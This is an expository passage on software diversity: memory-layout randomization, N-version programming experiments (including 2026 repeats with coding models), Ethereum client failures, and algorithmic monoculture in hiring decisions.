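Instruction-set randomization, which Geer suggested at the 2004 debate, scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key and unscrambles them just before the processor runs them. Code that an attacker injects was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into nonsense.

The method stops injected code, but the ban on running code from writable memory already does that with very little overhead. It does nothing against an attacker who reuses the program's own code, which unscrambles correctly. An attacker may also be able to guess the key one piece at a time. If the server's reaction shows when a single byte is right, a four-byte key takes about 500 guesses on average instead of 2 billion. The guesses for each byte add instead of multiplying, as the work did for an attacker who could practice on stacked defenses separately. Evans described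 an attack that used this kind of guessing to infect a protected server in under six minutes.

Compiler-based diversification changes a program's code before anyone installs it. In *E unibus pluram*, Franz proposed an app store whose compiler would make a unique but functionally identical copy for each download, so an attacker could not study a copy that exactly matched the victim's. Attackers can also compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, which is still present on unpatched machines. Diversifying each new release makes that comparison harder.

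*SoK* collected the slowdowns that researchers had measured by 2014:

| Method | Increase in running time |
|---|---|
| ASLR on 64-bit machines | 2% |
| ASLR on 32-bit machines | 9% |
| Diversifying code before distribution | Usually 1% to 11% |
| Instruction-set randomization, Apache web server | 62% |
| Instruction-set randomization, file-transfer server | 33% |
| Instruction-set randomization, mail server | 1,974% |

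The figures come from different tests, so only large differences between them are meaningful. *SoK* treats the study that produced the file-transfer and mail figures as an outlier, and another version of the method slowed a standard benchmark by 17 percent. The survey also cites an estimate that a defense must slow programs by less than about 5 to 10 percent to be widely adopted. Some compiler methods stayed within that limit, but instruction-set randomization did not.

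Compiler methods have other drawbacks. A store has to generate and keep many versions, although reusing repeated work can cut compilation time by up to 92 percent. Patches have to fit each copy. Developers who use crash reports to find common faults see the same fault at a different address in every copy unless someone translates the reports back to a standard layout. ASLR avoids most of these problems because every customer receives the same file and the differences appear only in memory. In 2014 it was the only randomizing defense in the survey that had reached wide use.

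### Vista and Geer's vindication

After Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would randomize memory addresses, Geer told eWeek in 2006 that he felt "total vindication." He said that in under three years, diversity had gone from "something you can get fired for" to a government research priority and a Microsoft product plan.

Microsoft's *Address Space Layout Randomization in Windows Vista* said that the feature would make Windows machines look different to malware and so make automated attacks harder, though it was no panacea. Vista could load a program or library in any of 256 places, which is only 8 bits of randomness, so a single guess had a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Microsoft's *Alleged Bugs in Windows Vista's ASLR Implementation* put the stack's randomness at up to 14 bits and conceded that PaX had more.

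If Slammer's 75,000 victims had been spread evenly over just 256 memory layouts and the worm had always used the same address, it would have taken over about 290 machines. It would have crashed the other 74,700 or so, assuming that a wrong address shut down the database until someone repaired it. That outcome is far better for confidential data, but not for a company that needs its database. If the databases had restarted automatically with the same layout, a worm that tried one address after another could have taken over each machine within 256 attempts.

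Randomization also didn't cover all software. According to Microsoft's *Windows Vista Address Space Layout Randomization*, the system's own programs and libraries were loaded at random addresses by default, but other companies had to opt in. If a program loaded even one library at a fixed address, attackers could find that library's code without guessing.

Geer's claim holds for the 2003 report's diagnosis, since Microsoft had accepted that identical copies make an attacker's work easier, but not for its main remedy, a cap on Windows' share. Vista left society dependent on Microsoft and weakened the case for a cap by making that dependence somewhat safer. Schneier told eWeek that the risk was greater than in 2003 because Windows had spread into mobile devices and embedded systems.

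### Flaws that every copy keeps

Cohen's rule that equivalent programs give the same outputs for the same inputs also limits what artificial diversity can do. If a banking program wrongly shows one customer's records to another, every correctly randomized copy does the same. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that many security holes are of this kind, where the program follows the rules of its language but does the wrong thing.

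Address space layout randomization (ASLR) did not protect against the flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging library. The library could fetch and run code from another computer if a certain kind of text appeared in a message it was recording, so an attacker did not need to know any memory address.

Similarly, address randomization can disrupt only some of the older worms. Code Red, Slammer and Witty all used buffer overflows, which it can disrupt, but none of Nimda's five ways of spreading depended on a memory address. eWeek reported in 2006 that about two thirds of worm attacks used buffer overflows, so even a perfect version of Vista's defense would not have stopped roughly a third of them.

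A stolen password also works on every copy that accepts it, however the program is arranged in memory. So does a malicious update with the supplier's valid signature. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Randomization could not have helped, because each machine was running the update as intended. Windows randomizes the layout of its kernel, but this did not prevent the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

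### Address randomization today

Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and iOS all use address space layout randomization (ASLR) by default. Thompson (2020) wrote in *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* that nearly every modern attack based on memory corruption first has to overcome ASLR. This suggests that ASLR makes attackers do extra work, but that determined attackers can overcome it.

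The protection still depends on how each system implements it. In November 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that searches for security flaws, reported that 64-bit Android kernels kept an important region of memory at a fixed address. On Pixel phones, the kernel also loaded at the same physical address every time, so an attacker who could already write to kernel memory could calculate where to write without needing a leaked address.

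Apple added a different kind of protection to the iPhone 17 in September 2025. The processor attaches a small tag to each block of memory and refuses access through a pointer (a stored address) whose tag does not match, so an attacker who knows the address also needs the right tag. The underlying technology has only 16 possible tags, so a blind guess will sometimes be right, and Apple also had to design the system to keep the tags secret. But a wrong guess normally stops the program at the faulty access, before the attacker has taken control.

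## Running independently written programs

Randomizing the copies of a program leaves its logical mistakes in every copy. A second program written from scratch by other people might not contain them. This is the idea behind N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting one another, and the system acts on the majority answer, as in the earlier example of three programs. The broader term design diversity covers any use of separately written programs that do the same job.

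With only two versions there is no majority, so designers have to choose a safe response to disagreement. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. A railway system in Gothenburg, Sweden, turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

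The promised benefit is large. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, at least two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a million, provided their failures are independent.

### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program checks 15 conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether they fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program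 then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. They counted a failure on an input if any of the program's 241 outputs was wrong. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs.

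If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j).$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no version fails and that exactly one does. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, calculates that the formula would give about 127 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above that figure. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

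Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so any habits shared by students at one university may not fully explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so by chance, the two programs would have shared about 0.3 failures.

Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

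Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. One objection is that most of the programmers were students with little experience. According to The Shape of Code, later experiments had much lower error rates, so using students may well have raised the number of failures. Their inexperience is less likely to explain why the failures coincided, because the participant with the most experience of real-time programming wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

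Failures that are not independent can still differ enough for voting to help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions from this experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. According to the counts in the original paper, the average version failed on 702 inputs in a million, while at least two members of the average group of three failed together on about 37. Voting therefore prevented about 95 percent of failures, but if failures had been independent, only about 1 per million would have remained. These figures are averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

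### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained how teams can work entirely separately and still produce programs that fail together. Of all the programs that teams might write to one specification, a share $\theta(x)$ fails on input $x$. This share measures how difficult the input is.

If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a particular input is $\theta(x)^2$. To find the chance for an input that arrives at random, we have to average this over all inputs. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\theta$. The variance of $\theta$ is the average of $(\theta-\mu)^2$, which works out as $E[\theta^2]-\mu^2$. Rearranging gives

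$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If the programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be only the first term, $\mu^2$. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in that case separately written programs fail together more often than they would if failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

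Suppose that 99 percent of inputs are so easy that every program handles them correctly, while each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on any of the remaining 1 percent, the hard inputs. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But they both fail on 1 percent of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. If one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

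Three programs with a majority vote would fail on 2.8 percent of the hard inputs, or 280 in a million inputs overall. That is a useful improvement on the 1,000 in a million for a single program, but still far more than the 3 in a million expected if the programs failed independently.

Voting can also do harm when most programs would get an input wrong, because adding versions then makes a wrong majority more likely. On an input that 60 percent of programs get wrong, a single program fails 60 percent of the time, a group of three fails 65 percent of the time and a group of five fails 68 percent of the time.

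Eckhardt and Lee used an invented but plausible range of difficulty to show how much this can matter. The average program in their example failed on two inputs in 10,000, and they wanted a system that failed on fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if they failed independently, but with the assumed range of difficulty, the system needed 17.

This makes it hard to prove that a system is safe. If tests show that each of two programs fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the pair can be assumed to fail less than once in a million only if the programs fail independently. Otherwise, the pair needs its own tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure. By the same reasoning, a rate below one in a million would require about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli,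 in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical systems need.

### Making the teams work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if managers require the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Method A then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$, and method B has another, $\theta_B$. The chance that a program from each fails on the same random input is

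$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If it is negative, two programs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose each method still has trouble with 1 percent of inputs, but not necessarily the same ones:

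| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Inputs in a million on which both fail | Covariance (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | +99 |
| One in 10 | 10 | +9 |
| One in 100 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −1 |

It is difficult to find methods that change which inputs are hard to handle. A new programming language may prevent some kinds of mistake, but programmers using it can still forget that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

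Keeping teams apart can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used separately written software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch these errors. Both companies used different kinds of processor in the same aircraft.

It is also unclear whether a second version is the best use of the money. In one experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, a two-version system prevented about 70 percent of the failures that its main version would have had alone. Its developers could have spent the same money on testing a single version, but each further round of testing tends to find fewer and less important faults. The better choice therefore depends on how reliable the first version already is.

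### When an attacker chooses the input

These models assume that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose them. If two of three versions fail on the same input, and only one input in a billion triggers the failure, ordinary users may never come across it. An attacker who finds that input can send it every time. Security then depends on whether the versions share a failure that is useful to an attacker, and how hard it is to find.

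Public vulnerability records give some idea of how often separately developed systems share flaws. Garcia and colleagues used the US National Vulnerability Database to compare 11 operating systems (55 possible pairs). Their first paper, *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, covered about 15 years of records, and *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (2013) extended this to 18 years. Several combinations had few vulnerabilities in common, so an organization that chose its systems carefully could have avoided most shared flaws.

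That finding applies to well-chosen combinations of systems, and random ones might not do as well. The authors also warn that the database has limitations. It contains only reported flaws, so it cannot show how many unknown ones two systems share.

Versions of an application can share a flaw but require different exploits. A review of more than 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007 found that when an application ran on several operating systems, its versions had the same flaw more than 80 percent of the time, but an attacker usually needed different code for each system. Changing the operating system can therefore slow down an attacker who relies on someone else's exploit, but the flaw remains for anyone able to adapt the attack.

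Programs from different teams can also contain the same library. Apache and nginx are separately written web servers, but both commonly use OpenSSL for encryption. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, disclosed in 2014, let attackers read memory from either server, so an organization that had installed both for diversity was no better protected against this attack. Finding such overlaps requires a list of the components in each product.

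### Ethereum's separately written clients

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by thousands of computers that must agree on every change. Several teams have each written a version of the client, the program these computers run, to a common specification. Each operator chooses among the competing versions, so different versions run across the network but usually not side by side on one machine.

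In September 2016 an attacker began sending transactions designed to overwhelm the Ethereum network. Most nodes ran a client called Geth, and on September 18 a block made Geth nodes run out of memory and crash. Parity, a client written by another team, could still process the block. Operators who switched to Parity could keep their nodes running while Geth's developers prepared a fix.

Client diversity did less to stop the attacks that followed. Ethereum charges a fee for each operation a transaction performs, and the attacker had found operations whose fees were far too low for the work they required. Those fees were part of the specification, so every client had to accept the transactions, and developers had to change the rules for the whole network.

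On November 24, two days after one of those rule changes, the clients Geth and Parity computed different results for the same transaction, and the network split into two chains. Geth had mishandled the removal of empty accounts when a transaction ran out of money for fees. Developers found a narrower version of the same mistake in Parity, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model for a difficult case.

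Since 2022, Ethereum has relied on validators, participants who deposit money and vote on blocks. A block becomes final when validators with at least two thirds of the deposits support it. The effect of a fault therefore depends on how many validators use the faulty client:

| Validators using the faulty client | If the client stops | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | Blocks still become final | The valid chain still becomes final |
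| Between one third and two thirds | No new blocks become final | Neither chain becomes final |
| More than two thirds | No new blocks become final | The invalid chain can become final |

The network can therefore survive a fault in a client with a small share, but if two clients fail together, their shares add up. In May 2023, Prysm and Teku, two separately written clients, both became overloaded while processing old attestations, which are validators' votes on blocks. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes on May 11 and for more than an hour on May 12. Other clients handled the same messages, and the network recovered.

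Old attestations caused trouble again on December 4, 2025, about five hours after an upgrade called Fusaka. According to *Fusaka Mainnet Prysm Incident* (2025), by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, nearly all Prysm nodes ran out of computing resources. *Post Fusaka issues summary* explains that the old attestations had made the nodes rebuild earlier states of the ledger. The incident lasted about four and a half hours, during which the network missed 248 of 1,344 possible blocks and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. Operators could fix the problem by restarting Prysm with a different setting.

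ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, put Prysm's share of validators at 22.71 percent on the day before the fault. Participation in voting fell to 74.7 percent, 8 points above the two-thirds needed to finalize blocks, so blocks kept becoming final. *What broke Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade* (Patrick, 2025) credits client diversity and quick fixes. The diversity was essential because the same fault would have stopped blocks from becoming final if more than a third of validators had been using Prysm. EtherWorld's *Post-Fusaka Ethereum* adds that none of the problems after the upgrade threatened the safety of the whole chain.

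Disagreeing with the network can also hurt an operator whose software is merely out of date. When new rules took effect on December 9, 2025, BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks, began producing invalid ones. Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025) traces this to code that the service had reused from a client called reth, which lacked a necessary change. The network rejected the invalid blocks and accepted only three from the service in about 55 minutes.

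If everyone had used one client, the network could not have split in November 2016, since all the nodes would have made the same mistake and agreed on the result. But node operators would also have had no working alternative that September. Ethereum's experience supports having several clients, provided that each has less than a third of the validators and that developers test them against one another before every rule change. It supports having only two clients much less strongly, because one of them must have at least half of the validators.

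### Whether AI makes second versions cheap

The cost of writing a program several times has kept N-version programming largely confined to safety-critical systems. AI that writes code could change that. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript tool Bun, reported a port of 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. But a port translates an existing program into another language, so it may remove flaws that depend on the old language while keeping the original design and any mistakes in it.

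Automatically generated variants, like randomized copies, keep any wrong answers that the original program gave. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used language models to rewrite parts of existing C programs, then proved that the new versions were functionally equivalent to the originals. Their compiled code and internal behavior differed, which could disrupt an attack that relies on those details.

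An AI system has to start from the specification to produce an independent design. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding tools and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

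On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. The other 21 had 429 shared failures, when only 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 possible pairs among these 21 versions, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of those 121 pairs, the two versions came from different coding tools. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

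The observed count of shared failures was 3.7 times the predicted one, compared with about 10 times in 1986, but this does not show that AI systems are more independent than students. One very poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for about three quarters of the predicted shared failures and so lowers the ratio. The researchers found 419 shared failures among the Python versions, compared with 24 expected under independence, and 419 among the Pascal versions, compared with 3 expected.

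Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with AI is a useful engineering strategy, because voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one poor version. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved on them much less. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because the majority had made the same mistake. All 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so voting could not have improved on any of them.

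A larger test had a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. On average, a single program solved 88 percent of problems completely, while voting groups of three solved 90 percent and groups of five 91 percent.

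The researchers also calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of that gain, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 percent. Varying the model made the most difference, varying the programming language made less, and varying the prompt made very little. The best pairing of models reached 97 percent reliability, but the stronger model in that pair reached 98 percent alone.

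These figures do not show why the programs failed together. Nogueira and colleagues calculated independence as if every test of a given kind were equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Similar training data could also contribute to the shortfall. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and often found that one mistake was behind many patterns of failure. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

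Both experiments used small, precisely specified tasks. The contest study also left out the largest models, which might make fewer mistakes or more similar ones. Neither experiment tested whether an attacker could find one input that compromised several versions.

AI has made it much cheaper to write a second version, but running it still costs money. Somebody has to update both versions whenever the requirements change, and decide what the system should do when their outputs differ. Developers can avoid much of this expense by using the second version only for testing. They run both programs on many inputs, investigate every difference, and release the better one. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, comparing any of the 27 failure-free versions with a faulty one would have exposed the fault, given enough inputs. Two versions with the same mistake about circles would have given matching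 answers, so comparing them would not have exposed it.

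## When many decision-makers rely on the same model

In the coding experiments of 2026, AI systems from different companies made the same mistake about circles, although nobody was attacking them. Shared mistakes do more harm when the systems help decide who gets a job or a loan. If every employer in a city screens applicants with the same program, a person it wrongly rejects can't get a job with any of them. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, model or training data.

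### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than the separate methods it replaces. This can happen under ordinary conditions, whereas the usual worry about a monoculture is a sudden shock, such as a new fungus or computer worm.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two firms' staffs make independent errors, but the vendor sells both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list still available.

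Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary, and that each firm cares only about hiring the outstanding one. One of the models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, gives each possible ranking the probability

$$\Pr[\text{ranking}] = \frac{\phi^{-d}}{Z},$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, $\phi$ measures accuracy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\phi = 3$ for a firm's staff, each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking a third as likely. The staff then put the outstanding candidate first 69.2 percent of the time and last 7.7 percent of the time. If the vendor is slightly better, with $\phi = 3.5$, these figures are 73.1 and 6.0 percent.

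When both firms buy the vendor's ranking, they miss the outstanding candidate only if that ranking puts the candidate last, which happens 6.0 percent of the time. When both rely on their own staff, the firm that hires first misses the candidate 30.8 percent of the time, but the other firm then makes its own judgment and hires the outstanding candidate in about 84 percent of these cases. Both firms therefore miss the candidate only 5.0 percent of the time, so the second opinion helps more than the vendor's extra accuracy.

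Each firm nevertheless has a reason to buy the ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| Firm's own method | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 47.5% | 45.9% |
| Vendor | 49.9% | 47.0% |

The vendor's ranking is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy it. Each ends up with a 47.0 percent chance when it could have had 47.5 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

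The harm in this example occurs only if the vendor puts the outstanding candidate first between about 71 and 75.5 percent of the time. The firms would not both use a less accurate ranking, and a more accurate one would be better than two independent opinions.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a harmful range exists whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either list is better on average than the one in second place on that list.
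- A firm that hires second does better on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. With three candidates, they also hold if the errors in candidates' scores follow a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often. But with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, the first condition can fail. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, because taking the next name on a list someone has already picked from is equivalent to drawing up a new list.

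The losses in their examples are small. In one, the average total quality of the people hired is about 4 percent lower when both firms use the algorithm. Candidates' qualities in that example average zero, which makes a small difference look larger as a percentage. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they take one another's behavior into account instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendations.

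Diversity did not change the average loss in the earlier formula for attacks. Here it can improve the average result, because the firms choose from the same candidates and one firm can hire a person the other overlooked.

### What applicants gain and lose

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the quality of the people hired, which is what employers care about. Applicants also care about which employer they work for. Peng and Garg (2024) studied this in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* and found that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average. If 30 firms each have one vacancy, about 30 people will be hired whether or not the firms rank applicants the same way. But if they do, the top applicants get several offers and can choose among them.

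Suppose two firms have one vacancy each and many people apply, half preferring one firm and half the other. If both firms use the same ranking, the top applicant gets the job they prefer and the second has an even chance of getting theirs, so on average 75 percent of those hired get the job they prefer. If the firms rank people independently, their first choices are probably two different people with one offer each, and only about 50 percent of those hired get the job they prefer.

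In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested Peng and Garg's predictions by having 20 language models rate real resumes against real job descriptions. They then simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. Applicants who found jobs did best, by their own preferences, when every firm used the same model, and worst when firms ranked people at random.

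A shared model also reduced the advantage of people who could send more applications. Under the shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When firms ranked people at random, they were about seven times as likely, since each application was a separate chance.

Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from five different companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

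Despite these results, people whom every firm rejects remain a concern. The average for applicants' job preferences counts only those who found a job, and half of the 60 applicants could not. The simulation also covers only one round of hiring. If employers keep using the same model, the same people may fail to get a job in every round.

### Measuring repeated failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call the tendency of the same people to be failed by every system they meet outcome homogenization. To measure it, they divide the observed rate at which every system fails a person by the rate expected if the systems failed people independently. If system $i$ fails a share $p_i$ of people, the measure for $k$ systems is

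$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the person})}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k}.$$

A failure can be a wrong classification or simply a rejection. If three systems each reject 20 percent of applicants, independence would lead all three to reject 0.8 percent ($0.2^3$), or 80 people in 10,000. The table shows how the measure changes in other cases:

| How the three systems decide | Rejected by all three, per 10,000 | $H$ |
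|---|---|---|
| Nobody fails all three | 0 | 0 |
| Independently, with the same risk for everyone | 80 | 1 |
| Independently, but half the applicants have a 10% risk at each system and half have a 30% risk | 140 | 1.75 |
| Identically | 2,000 | 25 |

In the third case, the systems have nothing in common, yet $H$ is above 1 because some applicants are more likely to be rejected everywhere. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same pattern, with inputs that are hard for every program in place of these applicants. A high $H$ therefore shows that the systems tend to reject the same people, but not that a shared algorithm is responsible or that the rejections are mistaken.

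The largest possible value also depends on the rejection rate. If each of the three systems rejects half of all applicants, identical decisions give $H = 4$ instead of 25. Comparing values from markets with very different rejection rates or numbers of systems is therefore misleading.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to have a higher $H$. They first tested this with shared training data, using datasets that included German credit records and US census surveys. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance, either on the same people or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing the sample generally raised $H$, although there were exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, $H$ was close to 1 for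 racial groups but higher for individuals, so checking for racial disparities could have missed it too.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models judged from photographs of celebrities whether each person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch on these photographs had a higher $H$ than those built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the other models avoid this.

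The method of adapting CLIP also affected $H$. Leaving CLIP unchanged and adding a simple classifier produced a higher $H$ than retraining all of it. The same pattern appeared with RoBERTa, a foundation model for text. But a method that changed less than 0.1 percent of RoBERTa's parameters gave about the same $H$ as retraining the whole model, so the share of parameters that models have in common does not reliably predict $H$. The text experiment included no models trained from scratch, so it did not test whether sharing a foundation model leads to a higher $H$ than not sharing one.

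Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for the same problem in commercial products in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Using 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found that all the available products tended to misclassify some of the same people. When one product improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another product already classified correctly, so it rarely helped those whom every product had misclassified.

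### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions by pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for many employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

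Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants it scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. The researchers counted these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider them further.

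Most employers had their own models, but the models relied on much of the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore be at a disadvantage with many employers for most of a year. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, and an applicant got the same score at every company that used the same model, but few applicants encountered the same model at two employers.

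About 10 percent of people who applied to four positions were rejected by all four, and 4 percent of those who applied to ten were rejected by all ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, these rates would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Bommasani and colleagues used a better baseline that accounted for each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate of complete rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

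For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an experiment that did not depend on a single vendor. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large companies. The share of applicants whom no company called back was close to the share expected if the companies had decided independently ($p = 0.69$). Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive result of centralized screening.

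That comparison is weaker than it appears. Kline and colleagues designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, so none should have been much harder to place than the others. Real applicants differ much more, and some would probably be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see how several vendors judged the same real people.

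Because pymetrics could rerun its models, the researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models and obtained results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models.

Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers simulated applications to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually chosen. Applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Most people in the data applied to only one position that pymetrics screened.

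The study also found racial disparities that combined figures concealed. US regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black people and 58.3 percent from white people, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6 percent of individual positions, the disparity for Black applicants met both criteria. These positions received about 26 percent of applications from Black people. An auditor who combines data from all of a vendor's clients can therefore miss disparities at particular employers.

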